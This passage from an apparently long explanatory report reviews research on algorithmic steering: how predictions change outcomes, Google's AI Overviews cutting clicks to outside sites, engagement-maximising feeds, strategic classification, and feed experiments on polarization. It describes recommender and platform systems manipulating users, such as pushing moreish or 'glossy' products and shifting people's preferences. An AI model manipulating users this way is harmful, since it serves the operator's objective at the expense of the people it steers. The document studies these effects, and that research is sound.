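*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that the same problem affects predictive models generally. It considers models whose predictions change people's outcomes but not their features. If the model is deterministic, people with the same features always get the same prediction, so past data alone cannot separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features.

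Suppose a lender adds 10 percentage points to a borrower's predicted risk for each missed payment, and its records show the default rate rising by 5 points with each one. Missed payments may be a sign of financial trouble, in which case the prediction has no effect. Or they may mean nothing, and each 10 points of predicted risk may raise the interest rate enough to cause 5 points of default. Both explanations fit the records. But if the lender halved the amount it adds to predicted risk, the default rate would still rise by 5 points per missed payment under the first explanation, and by only 2.5 points under the second.

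The lender could measure how its predictions affect defaults by randomising them. For example, it could sometimes give borrowers with two missed payments a higher or lower prediction than usual, chosen at random, and compare their default rates. It could then estimate the effect of any new model whose predictions fall within the range it had tried for similar borrowers. Regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random, but some operators already add random noise to predictions to protect privacy, and they could use that noise to measure the effect of their predictions.

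Without randomisation, an operator can sometimes still find the effect of its predictions if it has recorded them along with people's features and outcomes. Suppose the lender knows that missed payments by themselves raise the default rate in a straight line, but its model's predictions rise with the square of the number of missed payments. Any curve in the default rate must then come from the predictions. Rounding predictions into risk bands can also help, because borrowers with almost identical records can land in different bands, and a jump in the default rate between them reveals the effect of the band. The study of search ads used the same idea.

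These methods are reliable only if their assumptions hold. If missed payments themselves had a curved effect, the lender in the first case would wrongly attribute that effect to the predictions. Both methods also require the operator to have kept its old predictions.

### AI summaries above the results

Since Powermeter ended, Google has made a much larger change to its results page by adding AI Overviews. Google's AI writes these summaries from web pages, and they usually appear above the ordinary results, with links to some of the sources. Demoting a result mostly moves clicks from one site to another, but a summary can remove the need to visit any site.

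In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested the effect with another Chrome extension. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and followed each for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. They had planned for about 1,500, according to their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026). The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people and hid the overviews from 374, moving the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface.

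Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On these searches, people who saw the overview clicked on ordinary links to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. The overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%. They also raised the share of searches without any of these clicks from 54% to 72%. On searches that produced no overview, the two groups behaved almost alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later revised the estimates slightly, to a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in the share of searches without one.

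The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. There, people made 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. Google did not choose the position at random, so the difference between positions may partly reflect different kinds of search.

Across all searches, including those without an overview, hiding the overviews raised outside clicks from 0.52 to 0.64 per search. Measured in outside clicks, Google's performative power over these users was at least 0.12 clicks per search. The AI Mode group made only 0.36 outside clicks per search, which suggests that Google could steer people further. That comparison is weaker because many people in the group dropped out or installed other extensions to escape AI Mode.

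More than 95% of the people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change to Google or were not sure. Their ratings of the search experience were also nearly identical.

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, has argued that outside studies "inaccurately suggest dramatic declines in aggregate traffic", as Digiday reported. Overviews could reduce clicks per search without reducing total traffic if they led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant change in the number of searches, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% or more. They also counted total outside clicks on the affected searches over two weeks. People with overviews averaged 16, and people without them averaged 7.6 more.

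AI summaries explain only part of the decline in clicking. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to a public website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 60% of searches ended without an outside click when the extension left the overviews visible, and half still did when it hid them.

### Evidence without randomisation

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) uses browsing data from a panel of users. They clicked on a search result on 8% of pages with an overview and 15% of pages without one, and on a source cited in the overview on just 1% of pages that had one. The study makes no causal claim, because the questions people ask may differ when an overview appears. Agarwal and Sen's data can be used to check how much this matters. Among people with normal Google pages, searches with an overview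 led to 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, close to the 38% reduction that overviews caused in their experiment. The experiment was needed to establish that the simple comparison was nearly right in this case.

Google launched AI overviews in the United States in May 2024 but only began introducing them in the European Union in 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. By the end of 2024, monthly visits to the English articles had fallen by an average of 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French, an estimated loss of about 100 million visits a month.

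This is much smaller than the 38% in the experiment, but it averages over many visits that no overview could have affected. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google handles about 90% of searches. If overviews appeared on 18% of those searches, as outside audits suggest, and cut clicks by 38%, Wikipedia's search visits would fall by 2.5%. If they appeared on 42%, the fall would be 5.7%, so the two studies are roughly consistent.

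The Wikipedia estimate is less certain than the experimental one because it assumes that the language editions would otherwise have followed the same trend. It remains statistically significant only if departures from that shared trend after May 2024 were much smaller than the largest one before that date. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.53%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the language chosen for comparison.

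AI answers can also change which pages people read. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a test that The Washington Post ran on its site search in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer above the normal results. Each answer cited up to five of the newspaper's articles. The study concludes that the answers spread readers' collective attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. The share of readers who received AI answers varied from day to day, and those readers differed slightly from the others before they searched, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

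None of these studies covers the period since 31 August 2026, when Google gave all websites a setting that keeps their pages out of its AI search features. Google says the setting does not affect a site's ordinary ranking. Before then, a site could stay out of AI overviews only by giving up the text preview under its link, which reduced its clicks, according to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026). When Zyppy, a search consultancy, tried the new setting on its own site, the site's appearances in AI features fell by more than 99% within an hour. But Google can still write an overview from other sources and place it above the link of a site that has opted out.

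## When steering departs from social welfare

A navigation service that directs drivers around a closed bridge steers them to their benefit. A shop that displays its most profitable product first also steers its customers, who may or may not be worse off. Steering is misaligned when it serves the operator's objective but lowers social welfare compared with another system the operator could deploy. Social welfare covers everyone the system affects, including outsiders and the operator.

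AI researchers use "misaligned" in several senses. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish systems that fail to do what their developers want from systems that worsen harmful trends in society. A recommender that maximises clicks may do what its developers want and still get people addicted. Misaligned steering is a failure in the second sense, and it can get worse as the system gets better at doing what its developers want.

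The definition compares systems with each other because every ranking has to put something first, so none is neutral. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) recounts the MusicLab experiment, which ranked songs by unknown artists according to their past downloads. Songs with an early lead pulled further ahead, and different songs won when the researchers repeated the same set-up. A song's quality was a poor guide to its popularity. The ranking steered listeners even though nobody had chosen the winners, so steering alone cannot be the fault. The size of the loss in social welfare matters more than whether there is one, since hardly any operator deploys the best system it could.

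The argument that operators will steer people harmfully has four premises:

1. The operator pursues its own objective, such as profit, viewing time or accuracy.
2. It can move people's outcomes.
3. Its objective and social welfare rank the reachable outcomes differently.
4. Participants cannot easily notice the steering or leave.

The argument is that an operator in this position has a reason to choose a system that is worse for society, has the power to do so, and has little to fear from the people it steers. There is a serious objection to each of these premises.

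### Platforms that want happy users

Many operators say they want their users to be happy, which may also be good business in the long run. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) assume this motive is sincere and model a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. The platform cannot observe welfare, so it measures how long people stay and assumes that longer visits mean happier users.

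Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a considered self, and only the considered self's gains count as welfare. The considered self enjoys the content until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user continues to the next one even if the considered self wants to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this pull "moreishness".

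Suppose the considered self wants five videos on average. Each of these is worth 2 to it and takes up time worth 1, for a net gain of 1. Every video after that wastes time worth 1. Let p be the probability that a video draws the user into watching another, whether or not the considered self wants it. The user then watches p/(1 − p) unwanted videos on average.

| Content | p | Average videos watched | Net value to the user |
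|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on the impulsive self | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will tolerate | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Beyond that | above 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for twice as long | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The considered self decides whether to open the app, foreseeing how the visit will go. Once p passes 5/6, a visit would do more harm than good, so the user quits. As p increases, the platform sees viewing rise steadily and then collapse when people go "cold turkey". If it picks the content with the longest visits, it stops just short of the collapse, at a point where users gain nothing from visiting. Visits in the last row of the table are equally long but worth 10, so the platform cannot use viewing times to distinguish the two cases.

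In a variant of the model, moreish content is also more enjoyable. Some moreishness can then be good for users, but the content that produces the longest visits still gives them no net benefit.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest visits can be worse than the best content for users in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising viewing time is nearly the best a platform can do for its users. Kleinberg and colleagues compare some content to potato chips and some to salad, and in their model maximising engagement does no harm when the content is like salad.

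Even with good intentions, an operator can therefore steer people away from social welfare. It only has to maximise a measure that can diverge from welfare. Lerman proposes a reason why we should expect such a measure. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, and so easier to predict, which means a system trained to predict behaviour will mostly learn from them. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. The best evidence on whether real feeds work this way comes from experiments that change what people see in them.

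A platform could learn more by asking users how long they had meant to stay. In the example, they would say five videos when the logs show ten. But the platform should not simply minimise this difference, because it is also zero for people who have quit in disgust.

### How far power limits harm

An operator that can barely move people cannot do much harm by steering them, whatever its objective. Under certain conditions, performative power puts a number on this limit. As in Hardt and colleagues' bound on the gains from steering, any two models in the action set produce data at most 2P apart. Suppose that social welfare is an average over participants, that it depends only on the measured outcomes, and that it changes by at most K for each unit of distance. Then no choice of model can cost more than

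2KP

compared with the best model available. Compared with keeping the present system, the most it can cost is KP.

For example, suppose a video platform can change viewing by at most half an hour a day on average, and an hour's difference in viewing changes a viewer's welfare by at most $4. The worst model for viewers might add half an hour and the best might remove half an hour, a difference of one hour. The model the platform chooses therefore leaves viewers at most $4 a day worse off, on average, than the best model would.

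Many harms can fall outside this limit. If applicants cannot change their records or their chances of repaying, a bank has no power over those data, but it can still refuse loans to people who would have repaid, which harms them without steering them. The data may also leave out effects that matter. For example, viewing hours do not record how much sleep viewers lost, or how a platform affects people who never use it but live with the results of elections it may influence.

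Like P, the limit is an average, so a loss of $4 could mean that one viewer in a hundred loses $400 and the rest lose nothing. K also has to be large enough for the person whom a small change affects most. If a few extra bets could ruin a recovering gambler, K is so large that the limit rules out very little harm.

P also describes a single choice of system, but operators choose repeatedly. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) studies an operator that repeatedly predicts a yes-or-no outcome while accounting for its own influence on that outcome. One of its measures is how far the average outcome drifts from what it would have been if predictions had no effect.

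Finally, the limit needs an upper bound on P, and experiments like those on Google's results pages give only lower bounds.

### The price of correct sorting

Pursuing accuracy can reduce social welfare, even though accuracy seems like an objective that operators and society share. The lender in earlier sections, for example, causes the most defaults with its most accurate forecast. A firm's pursuit of accuracy can also burden people without changing anyone's true quality.

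Suppose a firm scores applicants from 0 to 10. Their natural scores are spread evenly over that range, and those with natural scores of 5 or more are qualified. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming better qualified. Each added point costs them 1 and acceptance is worth 2, so they will add as many as two points to get in. If the firm accepts scores of 5 or more, everyone with a natural score of at least 3 gets in.

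A firm that anticipates this sets the bar at 7. Only applicants who start at 5 or above find it worth reaching, so the firm sorts everyone correctly. But acceptance is worth 2, and reaching the bar uses up 1 of that for a qualified applicant who starts at 6 and all of it for one who starts at 5.

| Bar | Applicants sorted wrongly | Average cost for a qualified applicant to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|
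| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 |
| 8 | 10% | 0.9 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the figure in the last column the social burden. They prove that a firm cannot improve on the accuracy of the simple bar, here 5, without increasing this burden. The proof applies whenever looking better takes more effort or money the further a person has to go, and looking worse takes none. Bars above 7 are bad for both sides, because qualified applicants start to give up.

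Earlier research concentrated on the two ends of the range, a bar set without accounting for gaming and one set high enough to defeat it. Milli and colleagues argue that institutions should usually choose a bar between the two. In the table, raising the bar from 5 to 6 removes half the errors for an average burden of 0.1, while removing the other half adds 0.3 to the burden. Similarly, a university might drop an entrance test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the test barely improves admissions.

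Whether the bar of 7 is misaligned steering depends on how much harm wrong acceptances do. Applicants together spend the same amount on gaming at 5, 6 and 7, because those who game are always the ones within two points below the bar. Raising the bar from 5 to 7 shifts that spending from unqualified applicants to qualified ones. It also shuts out a fifth of all applicants, all of them unqualified, who each lose an acceptance worth 2. The higher bar therefore lowers total welfare if a wrong acceptance does less than 2 in harm to the firm and everyone else, and raises it if the harm is greater. Accepting an unqualified airline pilot could do far more harm than that, but the harm from putting an undeserving video channel on a recommended list might not exceed 2.

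A total also hides how the burden is divided between groups. If a second group of applicants has to spend 2 for each point, its members can profitably add at most one point, so those who start between 5 and 6 fall short of a bar of 7 although they are qualified. The average burden on the group's qualified members is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for other qualified applicants. At a bar of 6, the difference between the groups is only 0.1.

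Milli and colleagues prove that such gaps widen as the bar rises, and that under mild conditions the same happens when qualified members of one group start with lower scores. In their sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a lender that raised its bar to counter gaming would widen the gap between them.

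The burden also depends on the firm's power. If applicants could get something worth 1 elsewhere, they would add at most one point, and a bar of 6 would sort them correctly. Hardt and colleagues show that the accurate bar exceeds the simple one by exactly how much more the firm's offer is worth than the alternative, so better alternatives reduce the burden on qualified people.

The 2KP limit does not cover the burden if the firm records only final scores, because one applicant with a 7 may have spent 2 units of effort to get it while another spent none. The example also assumes that the effort is entirely wasted. If applicants raise their scores by studying and become better qualified, society gains something from their effort.

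### Products that look better than they are

In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) found that whether knowing more about its customers helps a platform serve them better depends on how long a bad product can keep looking good. Many economists expect more knowledge to help.

In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, at the highest price the user will pay. Each product is worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Users can discover that a product is bad only through bad news, such as a fault or a hidden charge. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning an attractive feature hides the bad news until the gloss wears off.

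At first, neither the platform nor its users know which products are glossy. The platform then learns this from data on similar customers. Users know that some products are glossy but do not realise that the platform can tell which, so they learn nothing from what it chooses to offer them.

Suppose a user thinks that a product has an even chance of being good, and half of all bad products are glossy. The user will pay 0.5. Without the data, the user breaks even on average. With the data, the platform knows that a product without gloss has a two-thirds chance of being good, and so is worth 0.67 on average, while a glossy one is worthless. The user pays 0.5 for either. The longer the user goes without bad news, the more confident they become and the more the platform can charge.

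If gloss fades quickly, users soon get the bad news and stop buying, so the platform avoids glossy products and users benefit from its data. If gloss lasts, glossy products are more profitable, and the data make users worse off. The platform's profits rise in both cases, so higher profits don't show whether its data help users.

When gloss lasts, adding products makes users worse off, provided there are already enough products and users rate them all about equally. Each extra product gives the platform another chance to find a glossy one that users will accept. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), reaches the same three results. They are theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues call for empirical research on how common this kind of manipulation is.

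An operator can also help people whose preferences it doesn't share. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver, Alice, who chooses among three routes. She picks the best one 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second best by mistake. A map that ranks the routes differently shows her only her best and worst routes, so she always chooses correctly. A map that shared her ranking would have shown her the best two, and she would have kept making her mistake.

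Steering therefore causes harm only when the operator's preferred outcome is worse for society than another available outcome, and a difference between the operator's ranking and society's is not enough. In an example from *Platform-Induced Coordination*, a platform is indifferent between three ways of deciding who sees whose posts, although they differ in users' welfare and in how polarised users become. The platform could choose the best of the three for its users and be no worse off.

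### Why people do not simply leave

The users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model know exactly what the app does to them and can quit at any time. This protects them from a net loss, but they still miss out on the visit worth 10 that the platform could have offered. A good alternative would help them more. If they could spend the time on something worth 4 in total, they would leave if a visit was worth less, and the platform could not raise p above 1/2.

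To leave, people also have to know that something is wrong, and few of those who lost Google's AI Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed. The problem is even harder to notice when an institution announces one rule and applies another, as in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*.

Suspicion would be a stronger defence. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, if users understood what the platform knew, they could treat any offer other than the product they already thought best as a sign of manipulation. The platform could then not use its data. But when gloss fades quickly, the platform would have steered users towards better products, and suspicious users would lose that benefit. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether users will adjust in time, whether warnings would change their behaviour, and how competition between platforms would affect the outcome.

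Users may also be able to steer the system in turn. *Can Users Fix Algorithms* (2025) models people who coordinate to influence what a recommender promotes, and finds conditions under which this raises their total welfare. A platform that values accurate personalisation also gains, so it has no reason to stop them. This is an objection to the idea that participants are helpless, but such coordination requires many people to notice the same problem and act together.

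### Whose preferences count?

Kleinberg and colleagues measure welfare only by what the considered self wants, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure it by the true quality of products. Both models hold the standard fixed while the platform steers. But steering can also change what people want, so the judgment of whether it made them better off may depend on when they are asked.

Suppose a listener rates an evening of jazz at 8 and an evening of pop at 5. A music platform that earns more from pop plays a little more of it each week. A year later, the listener rates pop at 9 and jazz at 4. If the platform had kept playing jazz, the listener's tastes would have stayed as they were.

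| Tastes used to judge | Platform plays pop | Platform keeps playing jazz |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's original tastes | 5 | 8 |
| The tastes that each policy leads to | 9 | 8 |
| The listener's later tastes | 9 | 4 |

Judging welfare by people's original tastes protects against manipulation, because steering can't change those tastes afterwards. But by that standard, a teacher who gets a bored pupil to love poetry has done the pupil no good, and nobody could ever outgrow a preference.

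If operators are judged instead by how satisfied people end up, they can meet that standard by making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues identified this incentive in recommenders. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from satisfaction alone whether a system respects people's agency or has changed what they want.

Another answer is to ask what people would want if they were better informed. This works well for the glossy product, which no informed buyer would choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats it as only part of the solution, because people's values can change even when they have made no mistake. The jazz listener, for example, knew what both kinds of music sounded like. Aiming to satisfy a person's current preferences is not a full solution either, because it also risks shifting those preferences in undesirable ways.

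Carroll and colleagues propose comparing people's tastes with what those tastes would have become without the recommender. This avoids having to say which tastes are better, but it treats any change that would have happened anyway as acceptable, including changes that come from advertising or from friends with a gambling habit.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight standards, one of which rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. It draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit to conclude that there may be no definitive answer to what is optimal when preferences change.

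Even when nobody's preferences change, people can disagree about how to combine them. Song and colleagues distinguish the greatest total welfare from "uplift", which requires every type of user to do better than they would alone. The system with the greatest total welfare never randomises its suggestions, but in some cases only one that does can make every type of user better off. In another example from *Platform-Induced Coordination*, the design that raises total welfare helps every user in the majority but leaves the one minority user much worse off. Whether this design serves society depends on whether the majority's gains can make up for that loss.

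Despite these disagreements, nearly any of these standards would count both the buyer of a glossy product and the viewers who wanted five videos but watched ten as harmed. The buyer would have refused the product with better information and regrets it once its appeal fades. The viewers did not want the last five videos beforehand and are not glad of them afterwards. The jazz listener is a harder case, because anyone who calls that steering misaligned has to explain why the earlier tastes should count for more than the later ones.

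## Steering by firms through feeds, shops and AI assistants

To judge whether a music platform wronged a jazz listener by turning them towards pop, we need to know both what the platform did and whose tastes count. An experiment might show that different playlists could change listeners' tastes. We would need another comparison to show that the platform's actual playlists had this effect, and evidence such as emails or test records to show that its managers knew listeners would be worse off.

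The Powermeter experiment showed that Google could cut a site's clicks by moving it down the page, although Google had not moved the sites in the study. Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that Google did reduce visits to other sites when it added AI Overviews. Neither experiment shows what anyone at Google knew or intended.

### Meta's experiments in 2020

The largest experiments on social media feeds concern politics. Many measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Researchers often report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle past about 4% of the others.

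Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that the median American user got 50.4% of their Facebook feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those on the other side. During the 2020 US election, the researchers, who included staff at Facebook's owner, Meta, ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For three months, they demoted everything from like-minded sources in the treated users' feeds. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

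*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) tested replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People then spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

Both experiments compare feeds that Meta was running with alternatives, so they are evidence about what Meta did as well as what it could do. Its algorithms kept people on the platforms longer, but the experiments provide no evidence that the algorithms changed anyone's politics. In Nyhan and colleagues' study, Meta could not block publication of the results and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan, although a Meta classifier determined which sources counted as like-minded.

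### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, selected posts by content rather than by author. *Science* published the results in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four.

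After three days without changes, the extension altered the treated users' feeds for a week. In one trial, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut users' exposure by 91%. These users finished 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group. In a parallel trial, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%, and users finished 2.5 degrees cooler than their control group. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that narrowly exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming). Users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X.

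The cooling shows only what X could do, because the researchers added the hostile posts themselves. If the measured effect is accurate, X's performative power over warmth towards the other party is at least 2.5 degrees. The warming is evidence about the feed X was actually running, because it compares that feed with a milder one X could have deployed. But people choose to follow some of the accounts that write hostile posts, so the result does not show that X's algorithm was responsible for the hostility they saw.

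A longer experiment found effects of a similar size. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues changed the desktop feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five rankings:

- one moved up posts that a classifier rated as constructive, for example because they showed compassion or reasoning;
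- another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage;
- a third added news from a range of reliable outlets;
- the remaining two replaced political posts, either with ones that defied party stereotypes or with ones likely to interest both sides.

Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. They also narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, partly because people cooled towards their own. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on social media, especially with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes. Users may therefore like a less polarizing feed less, which makes it harder to claim that the existing feeds work against their interests.

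The experiment's new rankings reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The Facebook and Reddit results fit what critics often suppose, that platforms accept polarization in order to hold people's attention. But X, at least on desktop computers, could apparently have had slightly less polarized users who stayed slightly longer, so the pursuit of viewing time does not explain its choice of ranking.

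### X's own algorithm

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the ranking that X had built, whereas the studies by Stray and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues tested rankings designed by researchers. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

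Of these users, 1,206 had been on the chronological feed before the experiment. Those the researchers switched to the algorithmic feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not change. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes.

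This is evidence that X did steer people, because the experiment tested the feed X actually offers its users. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%) and of posts by political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%), and a smaller share of posts by news organisations (11.3% versus 26.7%).

Elon Musk had bought the company the year before, but Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he owned it. An algorithm that rewards engagement could produce a conservative tilt without anyone intending it, so the effect on users' views does not show what the owner wanted.

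### Why some experiments found no change in attitudes

| Experiment | Users | Duration | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | Less from like-minded sources | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues, reduced exposure | 727 | 1 week | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues, increased exposure | 529 | 1 week | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees cooler to other party |
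| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Five new rankings | Polarization down 0.027 s.d. |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic | Views 0.12 s.d. more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological | None detected |

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation for the difference between their two groups may also apply to Meta's results. An algorithm introduces people to new accounts, and they keep following those accounts after it is switched off. In their experiment, 11.7% of the people who moved to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Even if the first group had gone back to chronological order, the share of their posts that came from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage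 points higher. Meta's users had spent years with its algorithms before the experiment, so a chronological feed would still have reflected the accounts the algorithms had led them to follow.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed might react differently to an algorithm anyway, perhaps because they care more about controlling what they see. The researchers' results held after they adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

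The study by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but it was also too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found. The two results are therefore compatible, and the lack of a detectable effect on Facebook does not mean that its feed had no influence.

The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up a median of 6.9% of what American Facebook users saw in 2020, but about half of what Gauthier and colleagues' participants saw on X. Facebook's chronological feed had more political content and less incivility than its algorithmic feed, and these two differences may have had opposite effects on attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, which are most likely to affect how people feel about the other party.

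None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone, because people writing posts had no reason to adapt to a few thousand altered feeds. If X demoted hostile posts across the whole platform, some writers would probably post fewer of them, and the effect on readers could be larger than the experiments suggest.

### What users say they want

A firm can change people's views without making them worse off by their own standards, so whether users object to what the algorithm selects is a separate question. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, collected the top ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They showed each person both sets in random order and asked about every tweet.

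The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents. Users liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall, but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones. These results show what the algorithm promoted and how people reacted to each tweet, but not whether the algorithm changed their attitudes in the long run.

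The researchers also ranked the same tweets by how much users said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry. It was also less partisan and hostile, mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for could therefore leave them with a more one-sided feed.

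Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held, such as tradition, caring or independence, with the values expressed in their feeds. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

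Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the cause. People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, and X's ranking can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like". A Democrat who argues with conservative posts may therefore lead the algorithm to show more of them. The researchers have not tested this mechanism causally, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

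Feeds can technically be ranked by values that users choose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave people controls for the values they wanted their X feeds to promote. Across 188 feeds, the resulting order was almost uncorrelated with X's own (average rank correlation 0.06). *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment that links the combination of personalisation and rewards for engagement to greater polarisation and more consumption of extreme content. The experiment did not test a real platform, so it does not show that any firm's feed has had these effects.

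### Default offers and placement in shops

Online shops rank products much as platforms rank posts. When several sellers offer the same item, a marketplace also decides which offer the main "buy" button selects by default. Suppose two sellers offer identical kettles, one for $30 and one for $33. Of every 100 shoppers, 90 press the main button, and the other 10 compare prices and buy the cheaper kettle. If the marketplace switches the default from the $30 offer to the $33 offer, shoppers pay $270 more in total and 90 of the 100 purchases go to the other seller, so the marketplace's power over which seller gets the sale is at least 0.9.

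An outsider could not work out this figure from sales records, for the same reason that search logs do not show the effect of position. An investigator would have to move offers at random or compare offers that nearly tied in the ranking, as Narayanan and Kalyanam did with search ads. Their study and Powermeter's measurements of shopping boxes show that placement can redirect people who may be about to buy something, though more clicks do not necessarily mean more purchases.

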